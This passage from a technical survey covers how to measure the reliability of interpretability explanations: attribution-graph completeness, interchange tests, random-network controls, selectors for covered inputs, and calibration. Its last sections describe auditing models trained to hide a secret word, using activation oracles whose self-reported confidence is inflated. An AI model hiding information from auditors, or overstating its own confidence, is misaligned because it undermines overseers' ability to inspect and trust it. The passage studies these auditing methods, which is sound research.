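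Attribution graphs have the best-developed measures of completeness. An error node, which stands for whatever the readable features miss, feeds into later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a researcher who traces the computation backwards has to stop there. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much the error nodes matter in three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every connection in the graph, and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
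2. Add up the influence along paths of every length, B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Read off from B how much each node influences the output.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies such graphs to conversations, defines the two scores that follow from this. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the words of the prompt rather than error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features, with paths weighted by their strength.

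Replacement is usually lower than completeness. For example, a chain might have three links from the prompt to the output, with each node getting 80% of its input from the previous step and 20% from an error node. Completeness is then 0.80, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their small model completes with "telephone". They compared two designs for the readable stand-in. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to all later layers, while per-layer transcoders have a separate set of features for each layer.

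| Design | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for one prompt, though the researchers also plotted averages over 260 prompts. The designs differ much more in replacement score than in completeness score, probably because cross-layer features shorten the chains. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer design and 3.7 with the per-layer one.

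Both scores also depend on how much of the graph the researcher keeps. The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept at their default setting. They simplify the graph further for the diagrams in their paper, but don't score those diagrams because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes another way of scoring, from the website Neuronpedia, that counts only the features someone has sorted into groups. A completeness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which graph was scored.

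Even on the full graph, a completeness of 0.80 on every prompt is different from a full account of 80% of prompts. Suppose one method scores 0.80 on each of 100 prompts, while another scores 1 on 80 prompts and 0 on the other 20. Both average 0.80, but if the researcher accepts only graphs that score at least 0.9, the first method has zero coverage and the second has 80%.

Error nodes can also decide the answer when they carry only a fifth of the influence. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the contributions to its output add up to more than zero. The features contribute +4.1 and −3.9, and the error nodes contribute −2. The features account for 8 of the 10 units of absolute influence, or 80%. They add up to +0.2, which predicts "yes", but the network's total is −1.8, so it answers "no". If this happened on every prompt, the explanation would account for 80% of the influence each time and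 still predict every answer wrongly. An average can also hide extreme cases, such as an obfuscated request for malware on which error nodes leave nearly everything unexplained.

Completeness measures how much of the computation the graph describes, so a high score does not show that the features work as the graph indicates, either. Only interventions can test whether they do. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from perfect.

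### Interchange tests and pairs of inputs

Each interchange test needs two inputs, a base and a source. If the selector accepts a share c of inputs and the researcher draws the two inputs independently, the selector accepts both with probability c². At 80% coverage, it accepts both inputs in only 64% of pairs. To accept both in 80% of pairs, it would have to accept about 89% of inputs.

The rule for mixed pairs can change the result considerably. In an example with invented failure rates, 80 of 100 inputs are covered and all 10,000 ordered pairs are run.

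| Base | Source | Pairs | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Covered | 6,400 | 5% | 320 |
| Covered | Not covered | 1,600 | 40% | 640 |
| Not covered | Covered | 1,600 | 40% | 640 |
| Not covered | Not covered | 400 | 60% | 240 |

Selective risk is 5% if both inputs must be covered, but 12% (960 failures out of 8,000) if only the base input must be. A researcher using either rule could report "80% coverage" next to the result.

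Requiring both inputs to be covered fits the claim better. The explanation assigns a role to some part of the network, and a swap tests whether that part has the same role on both inputs. If the researcher makes no claim about the source input, a failed swap does not contradict the claim. But a stricter selector then also changes the sources, so risk may fall partly because the remaining inputs resemble one another and the swaps are easier. The 12% figure helps check for this because it comes from a fixed set of sources.

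The c² formula fails when researchers pair inputs deliberately, as with the prompts about the capitals of France and Italy. A selector that decides by template would accept or reject both prompts together, so 80% of pairs would be covered. A selector that never rejected both prompts in a pair would cover only 60% of pairs. Researchers should count the covered pairs directly. A full report gives the coverage of inputs, the coverage of pairs, the risk when both inputs are covered, and the risk when only the base input is covered. The 6,400 pairs come from 80 inputs, so any confidence interval should treat the inputs as the sample.

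### Agreement by accident on a single input

Fixing these choices makes the risk axis well defined, but the score may still be unreliable. To study faithfulness on individual inputs, Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for each sentence, adding connections in order of importance. They expected unfaithfulness to fall as the circuit grew, but for one sentence it rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to around 80 in larger circuits.

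They offer two reasons. The first is that a test on a single input compares the circuit with the network at only one point. A small circuit may compute something quite different from the network and still match it there, just as two different curves can cross. Adding connections can bring the circuit closer to the network overall while moving it away at that point. The second reason is the division problem described above. The worst scores were mostly on sentences where the network barely preferred one verb form, while the absolute gap tended to be larger on the other sentences.

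Wu and colleagues conclude that this variation is "largely benign", which seems right when judging one circuit over many inputs. It matters more for a selector that accepts or rejects inputs one at a time, because an accidental match would put an input in the covered set. The remedy is to run several tests on each input. A wrong explanation with a 50% chance of passing each test has only a 3% chance of passing five independent tests. The tests that decide acceptance must also be separate from those that measure risk. Otherwise, the measured risk will be too low, because the covered inputs were selected for passing the same tests.

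The paper also proposes a "pessimistic" score, the worst unfaithfulness among all circuits of a given size or larger. For the sentence above, this score would be at least about 80 at 31 connections, instead of 0.267. It prevents a lucky match from counting as success, although its value still reflects the division by a small shift.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A score averaged over many inputs can still favour the wrong explanation. The standard faithfulness test sometimes gave the better score to the worse of two circuits found by a search method, as the background section mentioned. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also tests whether this happens without a search method, by making small changes to known circuits. It uses four tasks in trained language models and ten in small networks built to contain a specified mechanism. In each known circuit, some components were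 removed and the same number of others added, so that all the circuits had the same size.

They then gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score used KL divergence to measure how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the intact model's on 100 prompts. On most tasks, the behaviour score was how often the circuit gave the model's answer on 100 other prompts. On all 14 tasks, there were some pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the worse behaviour score. This happened in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the others.

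In those tests, the researchers filled the connections outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The error rate depended heavily on this choice. On the task about years, it was 4.4% with those activations and 53.4% with zeros. In the errors made with zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

With activations from other prompts, most of the mistakes were small. On the language-model tasks, the median loss was one percentage point, or one prompt in a test set of 100, and only 333 of 2,879 mistakes lost five points or more. Some of these reversals may be noise. The finding is good evidence against using faithfulness to choose between circuits with similar scores, and much stronger evidence against using zeros.

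To check whether the replaced activations caused the wrong rankings, the researchers picked 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the intact model's activations outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of activations per pair and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the restored activations could also have supplied information that a circuit would not have computed itself, so the experiment is a diagnosis and does not provide a better score.

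A researcher plotting a risk-coverage curve should therefore measure selective risk with at least two kinds of replacement and check agreement with the network's answers on separate prompts. If the order of two explanations depends on the replacement, the researcher should not rank them. Using several losses is not enough, because the worse circuit scored better on all three faithfulness measures in about 8% of comparisons between circuits that search methods found on the language-model tasks.

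### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this demonstration and argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites studies in which several kinds of method, including circuit discovery and causal abstraction, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to find.

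Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. On every layer, the probes on the real BERT did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the probes on the random copies.

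Two further experiments had more positive results. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies, though this margin was much smaller than the margin over guessing. In a test of whether another model represents where places are, the word representations explained about 45% of the variation in location before any further processing. The model's final layers did better than random ones, which suggests that it had learned something about geography beyond what was already in the words.

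The comparison gives a simple significance test. The researcher runs the whole method on B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so even 20 can be enough to meet a 0.05 threshold.

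To apply this to a risk-coverage curve, a researcher would repeat the whole procedure on each random network, including the search for an explanation and the fitting of the selector, and compare selective risk at the same coverage. A flexible selector can find a few inputs on which almost any explanation passes, so a low risk at 10% coverage is weak evidence for an explanation if random networks achieve it too. Other controls, such as shuffling the labels or resetting one block of the network, would test for different kinds of false discovery.

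An explanation that beats random networks may not be the only one that fits. In the toy network with two neurons, "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple and fit the ordinary runs equally well, so a report based only on those runs should list both as possible.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ends its argument with a reporting list. It asks researchers to

- state the behaviour, the input distribution, the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error;
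- report the risk that remains for the chosen explanation;
- say whether the evidence singles out one explanation or leaves several;
- give the uncertainty, including how far the result changes with the data, random seeds and choices of analysis;
- compare the result with random networks or similar controls;
- state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes, and which alternatives remain open.

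Researchers need not use the formal notation, but they should be able to say what they chose. The list exempts exploratory work.

The list does not cover which inputs the explanation leaves out, so a selective report also needs to state the unit, the rule for accepting it, the coverage of inputs and of pairs, and the kind and strength of the interventions. With invented numbers, the result for a year-comparison task might read: "The inputs came from nine templates in equal shares. We measured 0–1 loss against the network's own answers and swapped activations at full strength between independently drawn prompts. Input coverage was 80% and pair coverage was 64%. Selective risk was 5% with both prompts covered (95% interval 2% to 9%) and 12% with only the base covered. The lowest risk among 100 random networks at the same coverage was 31%."

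## Marking out the covered inputs by a rule

The most direct selector is a rule that specifies the inputs on which the explanation holds. For example, anyone can apply the rule "sentences without a negation" to a new sentence without running an intervention. Finding the right rule is hard. Researchers in causal abstraction started by running swaps on many pairs of inputs and looking for the largest group in which no swap failed.

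### The largest group without a failure

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, did this for BERT on a task about negation. BERT reads two sentences that differ in one word and decides whether the first implies the second. "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the second sentence implies the first. The proposed algorithm works out how the two words are related and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". The researchers tried 36 places where BERT might store the relation between the words, picked the most promising, and ran a swap there for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps.

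A greedy search then found four groups in which every swap matched the algorithm. They contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, so even the largest was less than 4% of the dataset. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The 98 examples used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "flowers" for "plants"), which suggests that the group is coherent in meaning. Geiger and colleagues note that larger groups may exist, because their search was not exhaustive and BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs.

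*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* turned the search into a graph problem. The researchers sampled 1,000 examples from a harder dataset and drew an edge between two examples if the swaps in both directions succeeded. A group without failures is then a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. The largest clique's share of the sample is the coverage at zero risk. BERT answered 88% of examples correctly, and the researchers sampled only from those, so a clique with half the sample would correspond to about 44% of the whole task.

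Requiring zero failures keeps the group small even when the explanation is nearly right. A group of 100 inputs involves 9,900 swaps between different inputs, and a single failure disqualifies the group. If an explanation fails a random 1% of swaps over 1,000 inputs, the largest group without a failure would almost certainly contain fewer than 250 inputs. Pîslar and colleagues call the criterion too rigid for this reason.

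### Combined causal models

Their alternative tolerates a chosen rate of failure and lets different explanations apply to different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The trained model gets all 1,000 possible inputs right. For each of its 12 layers, they tested several explanations of what the layer holds, such as the first number alone or the sum of the first two. To find each quantity, they trained a search method to identify a 256-dimensional part of the layer's activations that behaves like the quantity when swapped.

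Up to layer 4, the model still holds the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it has finished adding. Between those layers, every explanation that describes any intermediate step fails some tests. The sum of the first two numbers does better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. Pîslar and colleagues infer that the middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs.

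A combined causal model expresses this idea by dividing the inputs into cells and giving each cell its own explanation. Their illustration divides the sums x + y + z by the size of x:

- If x is 3 or less, the network adds x and y first.
- If x is 4, 5 or 6, it adds y and z first.
- If x is above 6, it holds only the total.

They call the last of these the trivial model. It makes no claim about how the network reached the total, so it passes every test at every layer. Inputs that no other explanation fits go there, and the strength of the combined model is the share of inputs that do not:

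strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

To assign the inputs, they draw an evaluation graph for each explanation. Each pair of inputs has a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, which is the share of its two swaps that pass. The faithfulness of an explanation on a group of inputs is the average weight over all pairs in the group. The assignment is then greedy:

1. Set a threshold for faithfulness.
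2. For each explanation, rank the unassigned inputs by how well they connect to the others, and add them to a group in that order, as long as the group's faithfulness stays at or above the threshold.
3. Assign the largest of these groups to its explanation and remove those inputs from the pool.
4. Repeat until no explanation can take more inputs, and give the rest to the trivial model.

The paper works through a case with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4. The better of two explanations has a faithfulness of 8/28, or 0.29, on all eight. The procedure keeps five inputs, on which this explanation scores 0.45. The other explanation passes no swaps among the remaining three, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model and the strength is 5/8.

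The experiments used faithfulness thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. On the addition task at layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single explanations at the strict thresholds, but not at 0.8. The second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", had 64 possible inputs. At layer 10 and a threshold of 1 (perfect faithfulness), no single explanation covered more than half of the inputs. One combination assigned some inputs to "the layer holds X" and others to "the layer holds X after any negation directly in front of it", and it covered 48 inputs (75%). Another covered 56 (88%). At a threshold of 0.8, every single and combined explanation covered all 64.

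The procedure starts with the largest group of inputs that any one explanation can cover and then adds to it, so a combination always covers at least as much as its best member. It is therefore not surprising that combinations did better. The size of the gain is informative, but each extra candidate explanation could also fit some inputs by accident. The random-network control would show how much of the gain comes from these accidental fits.

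### A risk-coverage curve under other names

Pîslar and colleagues plot strength against faithfulness and describe a trade-off between them. Their terms translate directly.

| Pîslar and colleagues | Selective prediction |
|---|---|
| Strength | Coverage |
| 1 − faithfulness | Selective risk |
| Trivial model | Abstention |
| Assignment of inputs to cells | Selector |
| Faithfulness threshold of 0.9 | Ceiling of 10% on selective risk |

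Swapping the plot's axes and subtracting faithfulness from 1 gives a risk-coverage curve. For the best combination on the logic task, the curve starts at 88% coverage with zero risk and reaches full coverage at a risk of 20% or less. The curves for the single explanations in that combination start below 50% coverage and also reach full coverage by 20% risk. Reporting only the scores at full coverage would leave out nearly all of the difference between the combination and the single explanations.

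The match is imperfect because an input's failures depend on which other inputs are in its group. Ranking inputs individually is not guaranteed to find the best group, and an exact search quickly becomes infeasible. The greedy result is therefore a lower bound on the coverage available at a given risk.

Dividing the inputs into cells also reduces the number of tests, because the threshold applies only to swaps within a cell. At 80% coverage, a single explanation has to account for 64% of all pairs, but two explanations that cover 40% each have to account for only 32% (0.4² + 0.4²). A report on a combined model should therefore also give the failure rate of swaps between cells.

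### From a list of inputs to a usable rule

The greedy procedure needs swap results before it can assign an input, and it outputs a list of inputs. A list is enough for a closed task. The logic task given to GPT-2 small has only 64 possible expressions, so the 88% coverage is exact. But if the task were to add numbers up to 1,000, a list built from a sample would not show whether the explanation applied to an input outside the sample, such as 212 + 45 + 7, until someone ran swaps on that input.

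A condition such as "x is 3 or less" would determine in advance which inputs are covered. But Pîslar and colleagues use that condition only to illustrate the definition, and the greedy search doesn't guarantee that its cells can be described so simply. To test whether they can, a researcher could split the inputs into two parts and fit everything on the first, including the search for the relevant activations, the cells, and a rule that predicts an input's cell from the input itself. The researcher would then freeze the rule, apply it to the second part, and only afterwards run the swaps there. Similar coverage and risk on both parts would show that the rule works on new inputs, while a jump in risk on the second part would mean that the cells mostly reflected chance features of the first.

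Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, take this step from a list to a rule. They draw the same kind of graph, accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs pass in both directions, and train a classifier to predict whether an unseen input belongs to the group. In one case they study Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt describes ten people who fill containers with liquids and then asks who filled a certain one. They test the explanation that the model looks up the name by its position in the list.

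Over 512 prompts that the model answered correctly, only 24% of pairs passed in both directions. The failures were concentrated in the middle of the list, which led to a rule that anyone can apply: assert the explanation if the question is about one of the first three people or the last person. On new prompts that met the rule, 90% of swaps passed. If the questions are spread evenly over the ten positions, the rule has 40% coverage and 10% selective risk.

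A second classifier used the model's internal features instead of the position, and 98% of swaps passed on the prompts it accepted. It also needs only one ordinary run of the model, so it can be applied before any swap. Whether it is the better selector depends on how many prompts it accepts, and its rule is much harder to understand than "the first three or the last". Li and colleagues report a "density" of 81% for the first rule and 97% for the second, but this is the share of pairs that pass in both directions, not coverage. All the prompts share one template and one pool of names, so neither result shows that the rule would hold for other kinds of lists.

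The uncovered inputs can also show what an explanation lacks. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, where 78% of swaps passed. In most of the covered inputs, "A and B" was false, so the answer equaled C. That place stored C, and the explanation failed when "A and B" was true. The researchers added "A and B" as a separate variable, repeated the analysis, and eventually recovered the whole formula.

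A rule can pass a held-out check and still mark out a group on which the explanation passes trivially. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the part of a city's representation that carries the language spoken there. Only 14.3% of held-out swaps succeeded overall, but they found two groups, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, in which about 98% succeeded. A classifier predicted the groups of unseen cities with 90% accuracy. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so the swaps would succeed even in a part of the network that played no role. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the part they found does not represent language in general.

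The same problem could affect the logic task. In half of the 64 expressions, X has no negation directly in front of it. Within that half, the explanation "the layer holds whether X is negated" predicts that no swap will change the answer, so it would reach 50% coverage at zero risk even if it were false. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* guards against this by requiring that at least one swap in the clique should change the answer, but one is very few. Computing the risk separately for swaps that should change the answer, and not applying the explanation to any group with hardly any such swaps, would be safer.

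Held-out checks are also possible for other kinds of explanation. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that suffice for an image classifier's answer, such as "harbour" for a picture of a ship. They split the images at random into two halves, list the most frequent explanations in each, and divide the number of explanations on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten have eight explanations in common, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. This score measures whether the same explanations recur, but it is not an error rate.

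### Rules that come with a guarantee

For a decade, researchers who explain a model's outputs rather than its mechanisms have attached explicit conditions to their explanations. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro (2016) warned that people make mistakes when an explanation does not show which inputs it covers. He proposed using an if-then rule that fixes the model's prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed this idea further in *Anchors*. For a program that classifies reviews, such a rule might be "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". Coverage is the share of inputs that meet the rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those inputs that receive the stated prediction, so selective risk is 1 minus precision.

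The guarantee is statistical. The user chooses a precision τ and a small probability of error δ, and the algorithm looks for a rule with

P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a model of any size that one can query often enough. The main difficulty is the number of queries. To be 95% confident that a single rule has a precision above 95%, one needs 59 successes in a row, and the search has to compare many rules. The Alan Turing Institute lists the number of queries among the method's limits. It adds that the search may find no rule if the required precision is too high, and that each anchor explains only one prediction. Still, in a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on unseen inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none.

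An anchor does not describe how the model works inside, but a mechanistic researcher could use the same kind of rule by searching for conditions on the input under which swaps pass at a chosen rate. The positional rule for Gemma is already close to this, but it does not guarantee a pass rate.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes hybrid models, in which a simple readable model answers some inputs and defers the others to an accurate black box. The readable model always decides whether to defer, so the selector is readable too. Earlier versions used linear models or lists of rules, and this paper adds decision trees. On the inputs that the tree answers, the question of faithfulness doesn't arise, because the tree that serves as the explanation also produces the answer.

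This guarantee holds however large the black box is, because the method does not explain it. When the hybrid defers fewer inputs to the black box, people can read more of its decisions, but it makes more mistakes. Its trade-off curve therefore shows errors on the task, rather than the errors about the network that a curve for a mechanistic explanation shows. Hybrids are an option for someone building a new system, but they do not help anyone understand an existing network.

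The strongest guarantee for a circuit comes from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start with a set of reference images and define a region that contains every image within a small distance ε of one of them. A circuit C is acceptable if, for every image z in the region,

distance between C's output on z and the full network's output on z ≤ δ

where δ is a chosen tolerance and the components outside the circuit have fixed values. The region contains infinitely many images, so no amount of testing can establish this. Instead, the researchers join the network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input, and ask a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. They begin with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the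 proof still succeeds.

They compared this with the usual approach, which checks the same tolerance only on sampled inputs. They ran both on small networks that classify everyday objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and on one that processes images for aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet).

| Dataset | Circuits that hold throughout the region: sampling | Circuits that hold throughout the region: proof | Seconds per circuit: sampling | Seconds per circuit: proof |
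|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 | 180 |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. Most circuits from sampling failed on inputs very close to images they had passed on, so checking a covered region at only a few points can miss failures.

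Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit tolerates a continuous range of replacement activations in the components outside it. Circuits found by setting those components to zero passed this test in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset, and circuits found by setting them to their average activations passed in 33% to 63%. These proofs took up to 90 minutes per circuit. The researchers acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

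The region is easy to use as a selector, because this only requires measuring the distance from a new image to the reference images. Inside the region, selective risk is zero at the chosen tolerance. But a new photograph of a ship will almost never be within a tiny pixel-by-pixel distance of an old one, so coverage of ordinary new photographs is probably close to zero. The proof is useful against small disturbances to known images, such as camera noise or deliberate tampering. By contrast, the positional rule for Gemma applies to new, untested prompts, but its 10% failure rate is only an estimate.

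## Scoring each explanation and calibrating when to abstain

A rule such as "the first three people or the last" works only when the failures follow a pattern that someone can describe. Otherwise, a researcher can use a confidence score and a threshold, as selective classifiers do. The score could be the share of repeated runs that produce the same explanation, or the output of a small classifier trained to recognise bad explanations. The quality of the curve depends on how well the score ranks the explanations, so the score need not be a calibrated probability.

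### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct explanation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 1 when every correct explanation scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 when the scores are uninformative. Below 0.5, the wrong explanations tend to have the higher scores.

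The earlier example has ten ranked inputs with errors at ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong input. The error at rank 5 is below four of the six correct inputs, and the other three errors are below all six, so the AUROC is (4 + 18)/24, or 0.92. The order of the scores determines the whole risk-coverage curve, because lowering the threshold adds explanations in that order. AUROC reduces the order to one number, so two curves with the same AUROC can have different shapes.

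Calibration is about the values of the scores. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts explanations into bins by score and averages the gap between what the scores promise and what happens:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of explanations in the bin) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose the top five of the ten inputs have an average score of 0.9 and the bottom five an average of 0.6. Four of the top five are correct (80%) and two of the bottom five are (40%). With these two groups as bins, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The average score is higher than the accuracy in both bins, so the scores are too high.

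If the researcher has labelled examples, this miscalibration is easy to fix. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number, Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits any increasing function. In the example, lowering scores around 0.9 to 0.8 and scores around 0.6 to 0.4 would bring the ECE to zero. But an increasing function keeps the scores in the same order, so the error stays at rank 5, and the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change. Giving every input a score of 0.6 would also bring the ECE to zero, since six of the ten are correct, but the scores would be useless for deciding which ones to withhold.

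Calibration matters when someone wants to choose a threshold from costs, as Chow did. If acting on a wrong explanation costs C and having a person check it costs c, his policy is to assert an explanation that is correct with probability p when

p > 1 − c/C

so a mistake that costs ten checks calls for a threshold of 0.9. The formula works only if a score of 0.9 really means 90%. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited models that choose among options supplied by the user and return a probability for each. For one poorly calibrated model, the 0.9 threshold led to an average cost of 0.99 checks per decision. After temperature scaling, the same threshold cost 0.79.

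Even a calibrated probability only describes accuracy across a group of cases. When a commercial model in the same audit returned a probability of 1.00, it was right 724 times out of 728, but the four errors had the same score as the correct answers.

### Activation oracles and the secret-word task

The most thorough study of confidence scores for explanations of a network's internal state concerns activation oracles. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder positions. At each one, the researchers take an activation vector h from the model under study, rescale it to the length of the oracle's own activation r, and add it:

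new activation = r + |r| × h/|h|

Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification of texts, and guessing the words before or after the point where the activations came from. An answer such as "the model is hiding the word 'moon'" is a claim about what the activations represent and doesn't identify a circuit. They describe the approach as closer to a black box than to mechanistic analysis.

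In one of their tests, a model gives hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle tries to name the word. It succeeded only 21% of the time, though the best earlier interpretability method reached just 4%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often answers even when it has little basis for an answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) adds that many answers are too vague to falsify, and that the oracles confidently invent details when pushed to be specific. Some apparent successes are also only paraphrases of text near the activations, a problem known as text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduces vagueness and invented detail, but this doesn't give users a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

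Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, tested a confidence score for oracles on the secret-word game. They chose this game because every question has an exact answer, so nobody has to grade the replies. The secret word never appears in the text, so text inversion can only produce a wrong answer. For each of 20 secret words, they sent 100 different prompts (such as "Hint me") to a separate copy of the model under study. They asked the oracle three versions of the question for each prompt, for 6,000 samples in total. They repeated this for four oracles, built on the open models Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

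On every sample they compared five ways of obtaining an answer and a confidence:

- **Log probability.** The oracle writes its answer freely, and the confidence is the probability it assigned to the answer word.
- **Agreement.** The oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness. The most frequent answer counts, and its share of the 20 is the confidence.
- **Self-report.** After answering, the oracle states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.
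- **Label scoring.** The question is the same, but the oracle doesn't write a reply. The researchers compute how probable it finds each of five fixed labels from "very low" to "very high", and use the probability of "very high".
- **Forced choice.** The researchers compute the probability of each of the 20 candidate words and scale these to add up to 1. The top word is the answer and its scaled probability is the confidence.

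The ranges below run across the four oracles, with agreement measured at the default level of randomness.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Log probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Self-report | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

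With forced choice, selective risk is between 35% and 47% at full coverage and at most 10% for every oracle on the most confident half of the answers. Self-reported confidence gives a flat risk-coverage curve. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample and was right on 21.7% of them, which accounts for its ECE of 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

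The oracles do carry information about their own reliability, because label scoring recovers a useful signal from the same question. The most probable label is nearly always "very high", but its probability relative to the other four varies with whether the answer is right. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that the written number reflects a tendency to sound sure that comes from training as a chat assistant.

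Forced choice changes the answers as well as the scores, an advantage the AUROC column doesn't show. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. The oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Forced choice found the right word on 32% to 48% of those samples. Torrielli and colleagues' explanation is that generic words take some of the probability from the secret word. Once only the candidates can receive probability, the secret word often gets the most.

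An auditor with the list of candidates could also build a selector without any score, by discarding every free-text answer that isn't on the list. By these figures, this would leave about 43% of the answers for Qwen3-8B, and only about 3% of those would be wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, it would leave only about 22%, whereas forced choice can cover half of the samples at a risk of 10% or less. Part of the benefit of forced choice therefore comes from knowing the candidates, and it would probably shrink if the list had thousands of entries or didn't include the correct answer.

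### What the auditor has to know in advance

Forced choice is the best method when the auditor has a list of possible answers, with or without labelled examples. If the answer has to be free text, the agreement score is the most reliable, and labelled examples improve its calibration. More randomness makes the 20 answers agree less, so the auditor can adjust it until average agreement matches average accuracy on a few secret words that are already known (five were enough). With more labels, a rescaled log probability is about as good and needs one answer instead of 20.

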